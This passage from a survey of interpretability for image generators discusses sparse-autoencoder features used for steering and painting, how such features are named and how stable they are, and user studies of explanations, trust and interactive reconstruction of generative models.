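The same features worked without retraining in SDXL Turbo's four-step mode and in Stable Diffusion XL, which takes 20 steps or more. Stable Diffusion XL needed one adjustment because it uses classifier-free guidance, a common technique that runs the network twice per step, with and without the prompt, and amplifies the difference between the two outputs. A feature added to both runs largely cancels out. In one example, a tiger texture failed to appear even at double strength. Adding the feature to the run with the prompt and subtracting it from the other worked best.

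### How features get their names

The pig-and-bunny test identifies features from a picture that already contains the desired object. Someone using an editor has no such picture, so they need named features they can search for.

Surkov and colleagues used GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images, to name the features of the composition block. For each feature, they showed it unrelated pictures, a series in which the feature was increasingly active, and the five pictures that activated the feature most, along with copies of those five that hid the areas where the feature was inactive. GPT-4o then named the feature in up to 15 words. Some names are precise, such as "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses", and others are vague, such as "Concept of containment or organized enclosure". The features of the other three blocks have subtler effects, and the method did not produce satisfactory names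 for them.

The researchers checked whether the names also describe what the features do. They added one feature at a time to a picture generated from an empty prompt and used CLIP to score how well the result matched the name. The average score was 0.19, compared with 0.21 for pictures that strongly activated the feature on their own and 0.12 for random pictures. They also generated pictures from the 100 prompts closest in meaning to each name. The feature was active somewhere in 60% of these pictures, compared with 6% of random ones. In the remaining 40%, the name may have been wrong, the picture may not have matched the prompt, or other features may have produced the concept. A gauge built on a single feature would miss many examples of its concept, as the kitchen generator's window unit did.

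*Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) names features with a method similar to GAN Dissection. It avoids language models because these can miscount objects, confuse positions or describe things that are not there. Instead, detection and segmentation programs outlined the objects in pictures from 40,000 prompts, and a feature received an object's name if their regions had an IoU above 0.5, a much stricter threshold than the 0.05 that Bau and colleagues used. Only things with an outline can be named this way, so the researchers also had to look at pictures to choose features for styles such as "cartoon".

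In *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents*, the interpretability company Goodfire names features by their effects. SDXL Turbo makes three pictures from an empty prompt with the feature added, and the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet labels what they show. This suits an editing tool, since users care what a control will do. But Goodfire found that the labels were often meaningless or misleading for features that encode position, such as one that is active only in the corners of pictures.

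### When layout and style can change

Tinaz and colleagues studied how a picture develops in Stable Diffusion 1.4, which they ran for 50 steps. They trained separate sparse autoencoders for the beginning, middle and end of the process.

To predict where an object will appear, their program looks up the names of the most active features at each position and marks the positions whose names are closest in meaning to a noun from the prompt. In a test on 5,000 prompts, predictions from the first step had an IoU of about 0.26 with the objects in the finished pictures. For two regions of equal size, that means about two-fifths of each lies inside the other. At that step, the model's own estimate of the final picture showed nothing recognisable. The predictions improved until about the middle of the process and then levelled off. An interface could therefore show a rough layout long before the picture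 is recognisable, and let the user cancel the picture if the layout is bad.

The researchers then tried to move a bee, a book and a dog into a chosen quarter of the picture by adding the object's features there and subtracting them elsewhere. They also added features for a cartoon look, a beach and a painting across the whole picture.

| Stage of the process | Moving an object | Changing the style |
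|---|---|---|
| First 40% | Works | Rearranges the picture but does not produce the style |
| Next 40% | Fails and causes distortions | Works, and objects stay in place |
| Last 20% | Changes only small details | Changes only fine texture |

In one case from the middle stage, the researchers tried to move a large book to the upper left. The book stayed in place, and a teacup in the upper left turned into a second book. Edits in the first stage needed a high strength, probably because some network connections carry information around the edited block.

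Surkov and colleagues found a similar order within a single step of SDXL Turbo, where earlier blocks affect composition and later blocks affect colour and texture. A layout brush therefore has to act at the right step in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and on the right block in SDXL Turbo. A control applied at the wrong step or block will have the wrong effect, even if it is named correctly.

### FLUX and other diffusion transformers

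Many newer image generators use transformers, the type of network behind chatbots. Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) studied one of them, the 12-billion-parameter FLUX.1, in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*. In their first attempts, more than 99% of the autoencoder's features were "dead", meaning almost never active. A few dimensions of FLUX's activations vary far more than the others, so the autoencoder could lower its loss by reconstructing just those. After the researchers rescaled the dimensions to vary equally, fewer than 30% of the features were dead.

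Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash described what each feature responded to and judged which pictures fitted the description. Features did better than single units on this test, although a few units scored extremely well. Steering was less reliable. An anime-style feature changed pictures made from the prompt "A cartoon" but not those made from "A person". Shabalin and colleagues suggest that a feature works only when the picture is already close to its subject. Steering at every step left visible flaws, so the researchers stopped steering after five of the seven steps. Subtracting a feature removed small details at most.

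Surkov and colleagues got good results on FLUX by adding a feature to the output of every layer from the 18th onwards. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) describes training the autoencoder on Stable Diffusion's text encoder instead. The autoencoder's features then correspond to words in the prompt rather than positions in the picture, so they would suit a slider better than a brush.

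*D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces feature names with a search box. For every feature, the program collects the 64 image patches that activate it most, each from a different picture. SigLIP 2, a network similar to CLIP, converts each patch into a list of numbers, and the program averages the lists. When a user types "red dress", the program converts the words with SigLIP 2 too and picks the feature whose average is most similar. The user can check the choice by looking at the feature's patches.

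A plain search for "red dress" tends to find features for dresses rather than redness, so the program can first subtract the list of numbers for "dress" from the list for "red dress". In an invented example with two numbers, one for dresses and one for redness, "red dress" is (0.8, 0.6) and "dress" is (1, 0). A dress feature at (1, 0) scores 0.8 against "red dress" and a red feature at (0, 1) scores 0.6, so the dress feature ranks higher. Subtracting "dress" leaves (−0.2, 0.6), or (−0.32, 0.95) when scaled to length 1. The dress feature now scores −0.32 and the red feature 0.95.

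Xu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 edits with three generators. They measured gain as the increase in similarity between the edited region and the query. Subtracting the object raised the average gain by 40%, 44% and 11%. The best dictionaries reached 86%, 86% and 78% of the gain from a reference direction, which the researchers computed by generating the target picture and comparing activations.

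These results somewhat overstate how well the edits would work in practice. The researchers used SigLIP 2 both to choose the features and to score the edits, and they reported each edit at whichever strength scored best. A real user would have to find that strength by eye, and overshooting can make the edit much worse. In one example, doubling the strength did not make a dress any redder, but it nearly doubled the change to the rest of the picture.

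### Two programs for painting with features

Surkov and colleagues built SAEPaint, a browser demo. The user generates a picture and can see which features were active and where. They then choose a feature, draw a mask over part of the picture and set a strength. The model generates the picture again with the feature's direction added under the mask. The researchers identify features by block and number; the tiger texture feature, for example, is #4977 in the style block. SAEPaint has versions for SDXL Turbo, Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX.

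The researchers found that features from the detail block work only where they fit the context. An ear feature, for example, works only on a head. Features from the mid.0 block have effects so subtle that a user might not notice them.

Goodfire's Paint With Ember (2025) hides more of the machinery. It uses the composition block of SDXL Turbo and a dictionary of 10,240 features. A single picture can involve hundreds of them, too many to paint with one by one, so the program groups them into a few "concepts". A scene might have three, labelled "background trees", "galloping horse" and "grassy field". The method, non-negative matrix factorisation, looks for features that occur together in the same places. It approximates every coefficient in the picture as

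coefficient = sum over all concepts of (concept's strength at that position × feature's weight in the concept)

For example, suppose "boat" consists of a sail feature with a weight of 0.7 and a hull feature with a weight of 0.3. Painting it at a strength of 10 gives the sail a coefficient of 7 and the hull a coefficient of 3 at each painted position.

| What the user does | What changes inside the model |
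|---|---|
| Paints a concept | Its strength at the painted positions |
| Drags it | The positions where it has that strength |
| Erases it | Its strength there, which becomes zero |
| Makes it stronger or weaker everywhere | Its strength at all positions, by the same factor |
| Adjusts its content | The weights of its features, for instance to turn a sailboat into a ship with large sails |

The effects of these controls adapt to the image, as doors do in GANPaint. A feature for holding one's hands to one's face in distress makes a monkey hold its paws to its face, and a "fighting" feature painted between two animals turns them to face each other.

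Goodfire reports that no single feature represented a cat's head, and that painting with only the strongest feature of the "cat head" concept produced an odd creature. Some concepts were stripes along the edge of the picture because the grouping had picked up features that encode position. Goodfire now excludes those features when it forms concepts. Written prompts also interacted unpredictably with the painting when the two conflicted, so the public version uses the prompt only for style.

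Goodfire based that last decision on "user testing" and says people enjoyed the restricted version more, but it does not report how many people took part, what they did or how it measured enjoyment. Surkov and colleagues report no user study of SAEPaint. The evidence for both programs therefore consists of examples chosen by their makers, who have not shown that a newcomer can find the right feature and get the picture they want.

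### Missing and unstable features

Retraining a sparse autoencoder can give a different set of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, showed this for language models by changing only the random initialization. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder weights and decoder direction both closely matched those of the same feature in the second dictionary. In Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features, only 30% were shared. In a much smaller model, 42% were shared, and across nine training runs about 35% of one dictionary's features had no match in any of the other eight.

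Many of the features with no match in another run had clear meanings, so any single dictionary misses some that another run would find. The overlap between dictionaries decreased with their size and increased with longer training. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activations but not a complete list of the concepts the model uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues offer a partial defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They trained 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an older language model, and found that a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average. This figure is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because the models differ and the test used only decoder directions. Most features reappeared either almost always or almost never. The unstable ones were active less often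 and tended to respond to superficial things such as punctuation or word fragments. Removing unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one to compensate for their rarity.

The unstable features occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, although their individual directions differed. Each run seems to divide this region along different axes, an ambiguity like the one in Locatello and colleagues' theorem. Gerasimov and colleagues built a more stable dictionary, with no loss of accuracy, by pooling several runs and keeping the features that recurred.

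All this evidence comes from language models, and the proportions may differ for image models. Instability also matters less to an artist than to an auditor. A tiger-texture brush is useful if it works reliably in the artist's version, even if another training run would not have found it. But retraining the dictionary could change or remove brushes that users rely on.

Missing features are a problem for both, and reconstruction accuracy is a poor guide to how many are missing. One of the 150 sparse autoencoders that Xu and colleagues trained reproduced 99.97% of the variance in the activations while using only 1.5% of its features, so a tool built on it would have offered very few editing controls.

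### Comparison with simpler methods

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, tested how well different methods steer a language model towards a concept, such as baseball, while it carries out an instruction. GPT-4o rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall rating was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them made it zero. Features from sparse autoencoders did worse than several simple baselines, and asking for the concept in the prompt worked much better than any other method.

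Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underrated the features because it relied on labels written by language models and used the same steering strength for every feature. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to the tags that people put on posts on Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites, kept only the best matches, and tuned the strength for each feature separately. For several of the sites, the features came close to the rating that AxBench had reported for LoRA, which changes the model's weights, but still fell short of prompting.

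That LoRA rating came from the benchmark's original concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new labels than on the old ones, which suggests that the new concepts were easier, so LoRA might have scored higher on them too. The rebuttal therefore shows that good labels and individual tuning help a great deal, but not that features match LoRA. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products.

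When editing a picture, users often want to change one part and keep the rest. Xu and colleagues' results for the generator SANA-Sprint can be used to compare editing with sparse features to prompting. Both measures in the table are multiplied by 1,000.

| Method | Gain in the target region | Change outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 37.9 | 392.8 |
| Reference direction, under a mask | 38.8 | 147.4 |
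| Single feature from the best dictionary, under a mask | 33.4 | 165.6 |

Rewriting the prompt gave a larger gain than using the feature but changed the rest of the picture more than twice as much. The feature probably changed the rest of the picture less mainly because of the mask, since the reference direction used the same mask and did better than the feature on both measures. But the reference direction requires the model to generate the target picture first, whereas the program can find a feature from a few typed words.

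## What interface design contributes to explainability research

Unit 314 in Bau and colleagues' kitchen generator matches parts of windows. Knowing this helps a researcher who wants to understand how the generator represents a kitchen. Someone making a picture wants to know other things, such as why the kitchen looks so dark and how to brighten it, and cannot learn them from the unit's label or activation.

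Norman (1986), in *Cognitive Engineering*, described a similar gap in everyday machines, where the quantities that are easy to control are often not the ones people care about. A person running a bath cares about the temperature and the total flow, but the two taps control hot and cold water separately. If the hot water is 60°C, the cold is 10°C, and each tap supplies 5 litres a minute, the bath fills at 10 litres a minute with water at 35°C. Opening the hot tap to 6 litres a minute raises the temperature to about 37°C but also raises the flow to 11. To get 40°C at the original flow, the person has to turn the hot tap up to 6 and the cold tap down to 4. A mixer tap makes both changes with one movement of a lever, much as a slider for a direction changes many numbers in fixed proportions.

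Norman's refrigerator had one control labelled "freezer" and another labelled "fresh food", but the two interacted. He suspected that one set the only thermostat and the other divided the cold air between the compartments. The labels gave him the wrong idea of how the refrigerator worked, and he could hardly correct that idea by experiment because the temperature took 24 hours to settle. The label on Shen and colleagues' glasses slider is similarly misleading, since the slider changed apparent gender more than it changed the glasses.

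Norman described two gulfs between a user and a machine. The gulf of execution is the distance between a goal and the actions that achieve it. The gulf of evaluation is the distance between the machine's state and the user's judgement of whether the goal has been met. A correct label on a unit does little to close either gulf if the user doesn't know how the unit will change the picture.

### Designing a display for one unit

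A designer who shows users an internal unit, such as unit 314, has to decide what to show with it, what to call it, when to show it, how to show its effects and whether to let users change it.

Bau and colleagues found that the unit is an unreliable window detector on its own. A gauge that combined several window units would probably miss fewer windows, and a brush would need several units anyway. But showing all 512 units in a layer would make the useful ones hard to find. *ID.8* (2023) describes a tool for creating visual stories with generative models. None of the people who tried it used its advanced options, such as the random seed and the denoising steps, and a panel of 512 units would be even harder to understand.

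"Window" is too broad a name for the gauge, and "window parts" would be more accurate. A button needs a name that describes its effect, which may differ from what the gauge shows. The designer can find out what the effect is only by forcing the unit on and off in many pictures.

A GAN produces its picture in one pass, so the gauge would normally appear beside the finished kitchen. In a diffusion model it could appear earlier, while the user can still cancel the picture. The interface could also let users open the details gradually. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* tested this with explanations of training data. According to the project's page, people who opened a detailed explanation step by step took in much more of it than people who saw only a summary, and reported a similar mental load. People who got all the details at once did not consistently do better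 than the summary group. For unit 314, the first view could highlight the window, and a click could add typical pictures and known failures.

Feedback matters most when a change has no visible effect. If a user switches off a unit associated with windows and the window stays, the unit may already have been at zero, other units may have compensated, or later layers may not use its output. The before-and-after images look the same in all three cases. Showing the unit's old and new activations would at least identify the first case.

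A read-only display keeps users from accidentally damaging the picture, but it also keeps them from finding out what a unit causes. If they can change only one unit, such as unit 314, and a window remains in the picture, they may wrongly conclude that the unit has nothing to do with windows. Letting them switch the whole group of window units on or off would make that mistake less likely.

### Mental models and predictions

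These decisions are meant to give the user a good mental model, a picture of how the system works that lets them predict its behaviour. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, distinguish two kinds. A person with a functional model knows how to use the system, while a person with a structural model also knows how and why it works. A GANPaint user who has learned that doors appear on buildings but not in the sky has a functional model. Knowing that later layers suppress the door signal in the sky would make the model more structural.

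Kulesza and colleagues judge explanations by their soundness, the extent to which each part of the explanation is true of the system, and their completeness, the extent to which the explanation covers the whole system. A third standard, simulatability, is how well a user can predict what the model will do. Researchers often associate it with the work of Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim.

In a hypothetical generator, three units draw a window whose size in pixels is 6 × A + 3 × B + C, where A, B and C are the units' activations. All three activations are 1, so the window covers 10 pixels. The table shows what users of three different displays would predict if they assumed their display was complete.

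| What the display tells the user | Sound | Complete | Predicted size with A off | Predicted size with B off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A draws windows | Yes | No | 0 | 10 |
| A, B and C contribute equally | No | Yes | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| The full formula | Yes | Yes | 4 | 7 |

The full formula gives the correct sizes. The first display contains nothing false, but it leads to the worst predictions.

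Kulesza and colleagues found something similar with a music recommender. They gave 17 people without a computer science background up to eight song recommendations each, with explanations on paper. The recommender chose songs by combining 100 decision trees, chains of yes-or-no questions about properties such as loudness. The soundest explanations showed a sample of the real trees, and the least sound showed a single question that roughly imitated them. The more complete explanations covered more of the process, including how the recommender found listeners with similar taste.

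Participants given explanations that were both sound and complete had three of the four highest scores for understanding, while those given sound but incomplete explanations had some of the lowest. The three people who trusted their explanations least had all received the single-question version, and one of that group wondered why it kept mentioning only loudness. With only four or five people per version, these results suggest a pattern but do not establish it.

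A complete explanation did not guarantee that users understood the system correctly. All participants had a sheet listing every song property the recommender could use, yet each at some point assumed that it used something else, such as the singer's tone of voice. Designers therefore have to test what users predict the system will do, as well as check what the display contains. Zimmermann and colleagues tested such predictions for single units of classifiers by asking people which photograph would activate a unit more. For generators, researchers have used interactive reconstruction, in which people adjust a model's controls until the output matches a target.

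### What users ask to have explained

Sun, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Explainability of Generative AI for Code through Scenario-based Design*, asked potential users what they wanted to know. They held nine online workshops with 43 employees of a large technology company, mostly software engineers, researchers and data scientists. Each workshop showed real output from a model that translated code, completed it or wrote it from a description, and presented a fictional engineer working with that model. Participants wrote down what the engineer would want to ask, grouped the questions and voted on the most important.

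Sun and colleagues sorted the questions into 11 kinds. The most common, at about 16%, concerned the input, for example how specific a request has to be. The next most common concerned what the model can produce, how it works overall, how well it performs, and how to change the input to get better results. Questions about why the model produced a particular output ranked seventh. Four kinds, including questions about input and control, were not prominent in an earlier study of AI systems that support decisions. The input to those systems is often fixed, whereas users of a generative model have to compose it.

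From this, Sun and colleagues conclude that researchers' focus on visualising a model's internal representations does not match what users need. When participants listed what a model's documentation should contain, examples and tutorials ranked first out of 12 categories, and an explanation of how the model operates ranked ninth.

That is a serious objection to putting units on a screen, but another part of the same study weakens it. Participants saw a mock-up in which selecting a piece of generated code highlighted the earlier text with the highest attention weights. These weights are internal to the model, and participants generally thought the display would help them understand the model and improve their input. People who don't know that a model has readable internals are unlikely to ask for them. However, reactions to a mock-up do not show that participants would use the real thing,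 and 40 of the 43 had already worked with AI.

Later evidence about other users is thinner. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. The participants looked for sources to check the answers and treated contradictions as a warning sign. Like the lay users in the studies that Huang and colleagues reviewed, they mainly wanted to know whether they could rely on the answer. The survey *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) finds that reviews of explainability for generative AI still pay too little attention to the needs of different audiences.

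### One option among many, or a design project of its own

Morris, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *The Design Space of Generative Models*, treat explainability as one of several choices a designer makes about an interface, alongside choices such as the medium, the timing and the format. Their table of interface options lists these for explainability:

| Part of the interface | Options |
|---|---|
| Input | How the model splits the input into tokens; how frequent the input is; which terms are blocked |
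| Output | Links from the output to the input; links to the training data; information embedded in the output, such as the prompt; whether filters or other constraints affected the output |

The list does not include hidden units, activations or directions. The accompanying text mentions the model's "inner workings" only in passing, in a discussion of how much detail to show with an output. A second table, on using generative models to prototype other products, has no entry for explainability. Morris and colleagues present both tables as preliminary, so these omissions reflect what seemed worth listing in 2022 and are not an argument against showing units.

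They argue that more explanation is not always better. Embedding the prompt in a generated picture could expose an artist's intellectual property, but in a clip-art program the prompt could describe the picture to blind users. By the same reasoning, a display of a model's internal units that suits an auditor could be a nuisance in a drawing program.

In *Interpretative Interfaces*, a workshop paper for CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, Benabdallah (2026) argues that interpretability is an interaction design project and not purely a technical one. In Benabdallah's view, an explanation adds another layer between the user and the model and presents the system as the authority on itself. Benabdallah holds that people understand a complex system better when they can handle it and record their own interpretations. Benabdallah bases this approach on the book, which readers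 came to question and annotate once it had margins to write in.

In the proposed interface, a user picks a token and follows it through the layers of a language model. The program reduces the token's activations at each layer to a point on a flat map, so the user sees a path and can attach notes to it. Benabdallah is also designing a "swatchbook" of different ways to draw the layers, on the principle that no single view is the correct one. The prototype uses the 12-layer GPT-2 and was still unfinished in March 2026. Workshops with scientists, teachers and artists were planned for later, so there is no evidence yet that using the interface teaches people anything true about the model.

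The opposing concern is that users will mistake a display for the model, when the display is readable because it leaves things out. Suppose two tokens have activations (4, 2, 1) and (4, 2, −1), and the third number varies least across all tokens. A two-dimensional map that keeps the two most variable numbers puts both tokens at the same point. If the next layer responds only to the third number, the map hides the only difference that affects that layer's output. GPT-2 has 768 numbers per token at each layer, so a two-dimensional map of them leaves out far more.

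*Beware the Rationalization Trap*, a position paper on explaining language models, argues that explanations succeed only if they are high quality, complete and suited to the user's mental model. Language is a special risk because people have strong expectations about it from their own experience. Benabdallah partly agrees, citing the media theorist Johanna Drucker's argument that visual displays are interpretations, and wants interfaces to make this obvious. Only a test could show whether users would keep it in mind.

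### When a readable explanation misleads

Written descriptions can make people feel that they understand an AI system better. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts that explained the decisions of AI systems, with and without a description written by a language model. On five-point scales, the descriptions raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 and of their trust by 0.26. The people who knew least about such charts gained most. The study did not test whether anyone understood the systems better, so some of the gain may have been misplaced confidence.

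In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) tested how false explanations affect trust. They asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters choosing headlines with an AI assistant. Some of the suggestions came with deliberately false explanations written by the model. When people rated each response separately, trust averaged nearly 4 out of 5 and did not differ significantly between kinds of response, including those with no explanation. When they ranked responses side by side, they trusted those with explanations more than those without, and ranked the false explanations lower. Chatbot users normally see one answer at a time, so they rarely get to compare responses this way.

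Kim and colleagues tested whether explanations change which answers people accept by giving 308 people difficult questions with prepared chatbot answers. Adding an explanation made people rely more on the answer, whether it was right or wrong. Adding links to sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself.

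Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, included the visible reasoning that many chatbots now produce among the explanations they evaluated. They split 125 people into five groups of 25 and gave each person eight hard science and mathematics problems with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for correctly judging whether answers were right.

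| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| R1's reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of that text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text and one-sided arguments make people accept answers regardless of whether they are correct, but their figures only partly support this. Reasoning text raised the acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points and left the acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The one-sided argument raised the acceptance of wrong answers by only 3.8 points, or about four answers in a group that judged roughly 100.

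The result most relevant to faithfulness is that participants said the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for R1's own reasoning text. Another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote those arguments afterwards, so they were not a record of how R1 had reached its answers. A designer who relied on users' helpfulness ratings would therefore have chosen the explanation with no connection to R1's computation. When people found R1's reasoning text helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers but judged only 55.8% correctly.

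The kind of flaw also matters. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one AI judgement of a moral situation, with or without a planted error in its step-by-step reasoning. They tested flawed reasoning, not unfaithful reasoning.

| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| A step missing | 39.4% | 2.86 |
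| A contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| An invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Readers caught most false statements but missed most gaps. In Kulesza and colleagues' terms, they noticed unsound explanations more easily than incomplete ones. If the same holds for displays of units, users are more likely to spot a wrong label than to realise that half the units that produce a window are not shown. Confident wording made errors harder to detect but did not change how much people trusted the system.

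Arranging the reasoning more clearly may not help much either. *ReTrace* (2025) compared plain reasoning text with two interactive diagrams of the same reasoning. People judged answers correctly in 17 of 18 cases with the text, and in 16 and 17 with the diagrams, but the questions were too easy to show much difference.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) ran the closest thing to a simulatability test of visible reasoning in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*. They took reasoning texts from two models, deleted one sentence at a time and let the model rewrite a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it. They then showed 80 people a later sentence with four earlier ones and asked which of the four had influenced it. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. Their accuracy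 was 37.8% on DeepSeek R1's texts and 20.9% on Qwen3's.

The test probably makes people look somewhat worse than they are. In one example, the problem and an early sentence both give the length of a sprint, and the model later repeats it. Deleting the early sentence changes nothing, because the length is still in the problem. The sentence that counts as influential is "let me break this down step by step", which contains no information about the sprint. Deleting sentences one at a time overlooks duplicated information, just as switching off one unit at a time overlooks units that can replace each other. But the participants knew they were looking for the effect of a single deletion, and they could see what the later sentence would become. Even so, they could hardly predict what the model would do from reading its reasoning.

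## Measuring whether people understand the controls

Someone who understands a set of sliders should be able to make a particular picture with them, and do so faster than someone who moves them at random. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) built a test on this idea in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*. The test needs only a generator, some sliders and people to move them, whereas measures of disentanglement require data whose true properties are known and don't involve users.

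### Matching a target with unlabelled sliders

In interactive reconstruction, a participant sees two items from the same generator and moves unlabelled sliders until one matches the other. The task requires a generator g, which turns a latent vector z into an item g(z), an allowed range for each latent number, a measure d of the distance between two items, and a threshold ε. Each question has four steps:

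1. The program picks two latent vectors at random, z for the starting item and z′ for the target.
2. It displays g(z) and g(z′) and a percentage that shows how closely they agree.
3. The participant moves the sliders, one for each latent number, and the program redraws g(z) after every change.
4. The question ends when d(g(z), g(z′)) ≤ ε. Participants who have tried for a set time, such as 30 seconds, may skip it.

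The target is always within reach, because the same generator made it.

The distance measure has to suit the data. For simple white shapes on black, Ross and colleagues added up the pixel differences between the two pictures, divided by the total brightness of both, and required a result of 0.1 or less. Two shapes of 100 pixels each that share 80 pixels differ at 40, so their distance is 40/200, or 0.2. They would have to share at least 90 to pass. The program also records every slider movement, and the researchers used these records to calculate how long people took, how far they moved the sliders and how much error remained along the way.

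They first used two artificial datasets, each with five known properties. dSprites contains shapes that vary in outline, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. Sinelines contains curves that combine a straight line with a wave:

height at time t = z₁t + z₂ + z₃ sin(z₄t + z₅)

The five numbers set the line's slope and starting height and the wave's amplitude, frequency and phase.

For each dataset, the researchers compared three models with five sliders. The ground-truth model had one slider per property. The ordinary autoencoder's training did not encourage it to separate the properties. The variational autoencoder was trained with an extra penalty that tends to separate them somewhat.

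Ross and colleagues also built an alternative test, the single-dimension task, which resembles earlier tests for classifiers. The participant sees one item and judges whether a particular latent number is low, medium or high. The screen also shows sample items for comparison, either sorted into those three groups or arranged in rows in order of increasing value. Guessing would give 33% correct.

### Results for shapes and curves

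The researchers recruited 90 workers on Mechanical Turk. Fifteen took each test on each dataset, with the two versions of the single-dimension task counted as separate tests, and each worker used all three models. The table gives average results, with the sorted-group version of the single-dimension task in the last column. Disentanglement ranges from 0 to 1 and difficulty from 1 to 7.

| Dataset and model | Disentanglement | Reconstructions completed | Rated difficulty of reconstruction | Single-dimension answers correct |
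|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% | 6.9 | 61% |
| dSprites, variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 51% | 6.2 | 76% |
| dSprites, ground truth | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 | 75% |
| Sinelines, autoencoder | 0.21 | 34% | 5.9 | 81% |
| Sinelines, variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 63% | 4.1 | 67% |
| Sinelines, ground truth | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 | 65% |

The models ranked in the same order by completion rate as by disentanglement on both datasets. The difference between the autoencoder and the ground truth was significant even at the very strict threshold the researchers set because they ran 435 statistical tests. The variational autoencoder, which ranked between them, did not differ significantly from either. A test with 15 people can therefore distinguish a very good set of sliders from a very bad one, but a designer choosing between two similar models would need many more participants.

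Three graduate students tried the tests while thinking aloud. One worked out all five sliders of the dSprites ground-truth model during the first question, but could not tell what the autoencoder's sliders did. With the variational autoencoder, the same student identified a slider for size and two that moved the shape diagonally. This agreed with the researchers' analysis, which found that three of the five latent numbers together encoded size and position.

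### Why the multiple-choice test failed

On the single-dimension task with Sinelines, the autoencoder, the most entangled of the three models, did better by 81% to 65%. Neither this difference nor any other between models on this task passed the strict threshold. People's confidence and how far they felt the control made sense were also almost the same for every model.

Participants could answer without working out what the latent number did. They looked for the group of samples that most resembled the item in front of them and chose that group's label. One called this "blind trust" in visual matching. Another first formed hypotheses about the latent numbers, then found them irrelevant to the answer.

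The samples also made some questions easy or hard for reasons unrelated to understanding. The autoencoder's "low" and "high" groups on Sinelines sometimes contained curves that all looked alike, which made matching easy. With the ground-truth model, questions about rotation and phase could be hard because both properties are circular. A shape turned by 1 degree looks almost the same as one turned by 359 degrees, but the correct answers are "low" and "high". On some of these questions people did no better than guessing, although rotation is one of the easiest properties to understand.

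The layout of the samples also mattered. When the samples formed rows, workers were almost perfect on the shape's vertical position but struggled with its horizontal position, because the shape moved in the same direction as the row. A live slider avoids this confusion because the shape moves as the participant moves the slider.

### Handwritten digits

Ross and colleagues then used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose true properties are unknown, and added three models. The β-TCVAE is a variational autoencoder with a stronger penalty when its latent numbers depend on one another. InfoGAN is a GAN that learns to separate the digit's identity from its style without labels. The semi-supervised model is a β-TCVAE that also received the correct digit during training, so users choose the digit with buttons and adjust the style with sliders.

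This time each of 105 workers used only one model. They had seven questions and had to reach an IoU of 0.75 with the target.

| Model | Completed, 5 latent numbers | Difficulty, 5 latent numbers | Completed, 10 latent numbers | Difficulty, 10 latent numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 38% | 5.6 | 35% | 5.3 |
| Variational autoencoder | 40% | 5.9 | not tested | not tested |
| InfoGAN | 51% | 5.7 | not tested | not tested |
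| β-TCVAE | 62% | 5.0 | not tested | not tested |
| Semi-supervised | 73% | 3.4 | 71% | 4.4 |

The average score for the autoencoder barely fell when the model had twice as many latent numbers, but the typical worker's score dropped from three questions out of seven to one. One was the lowest possible score because the researchers excluded workers who solved none. They kept 88% of the workers who used the larger semi-supervised model but only 42% of those who used the larger autoencoder. The exclusions removed low scores mainly from the hardest model, so the real gap was probably wider than the table shows.

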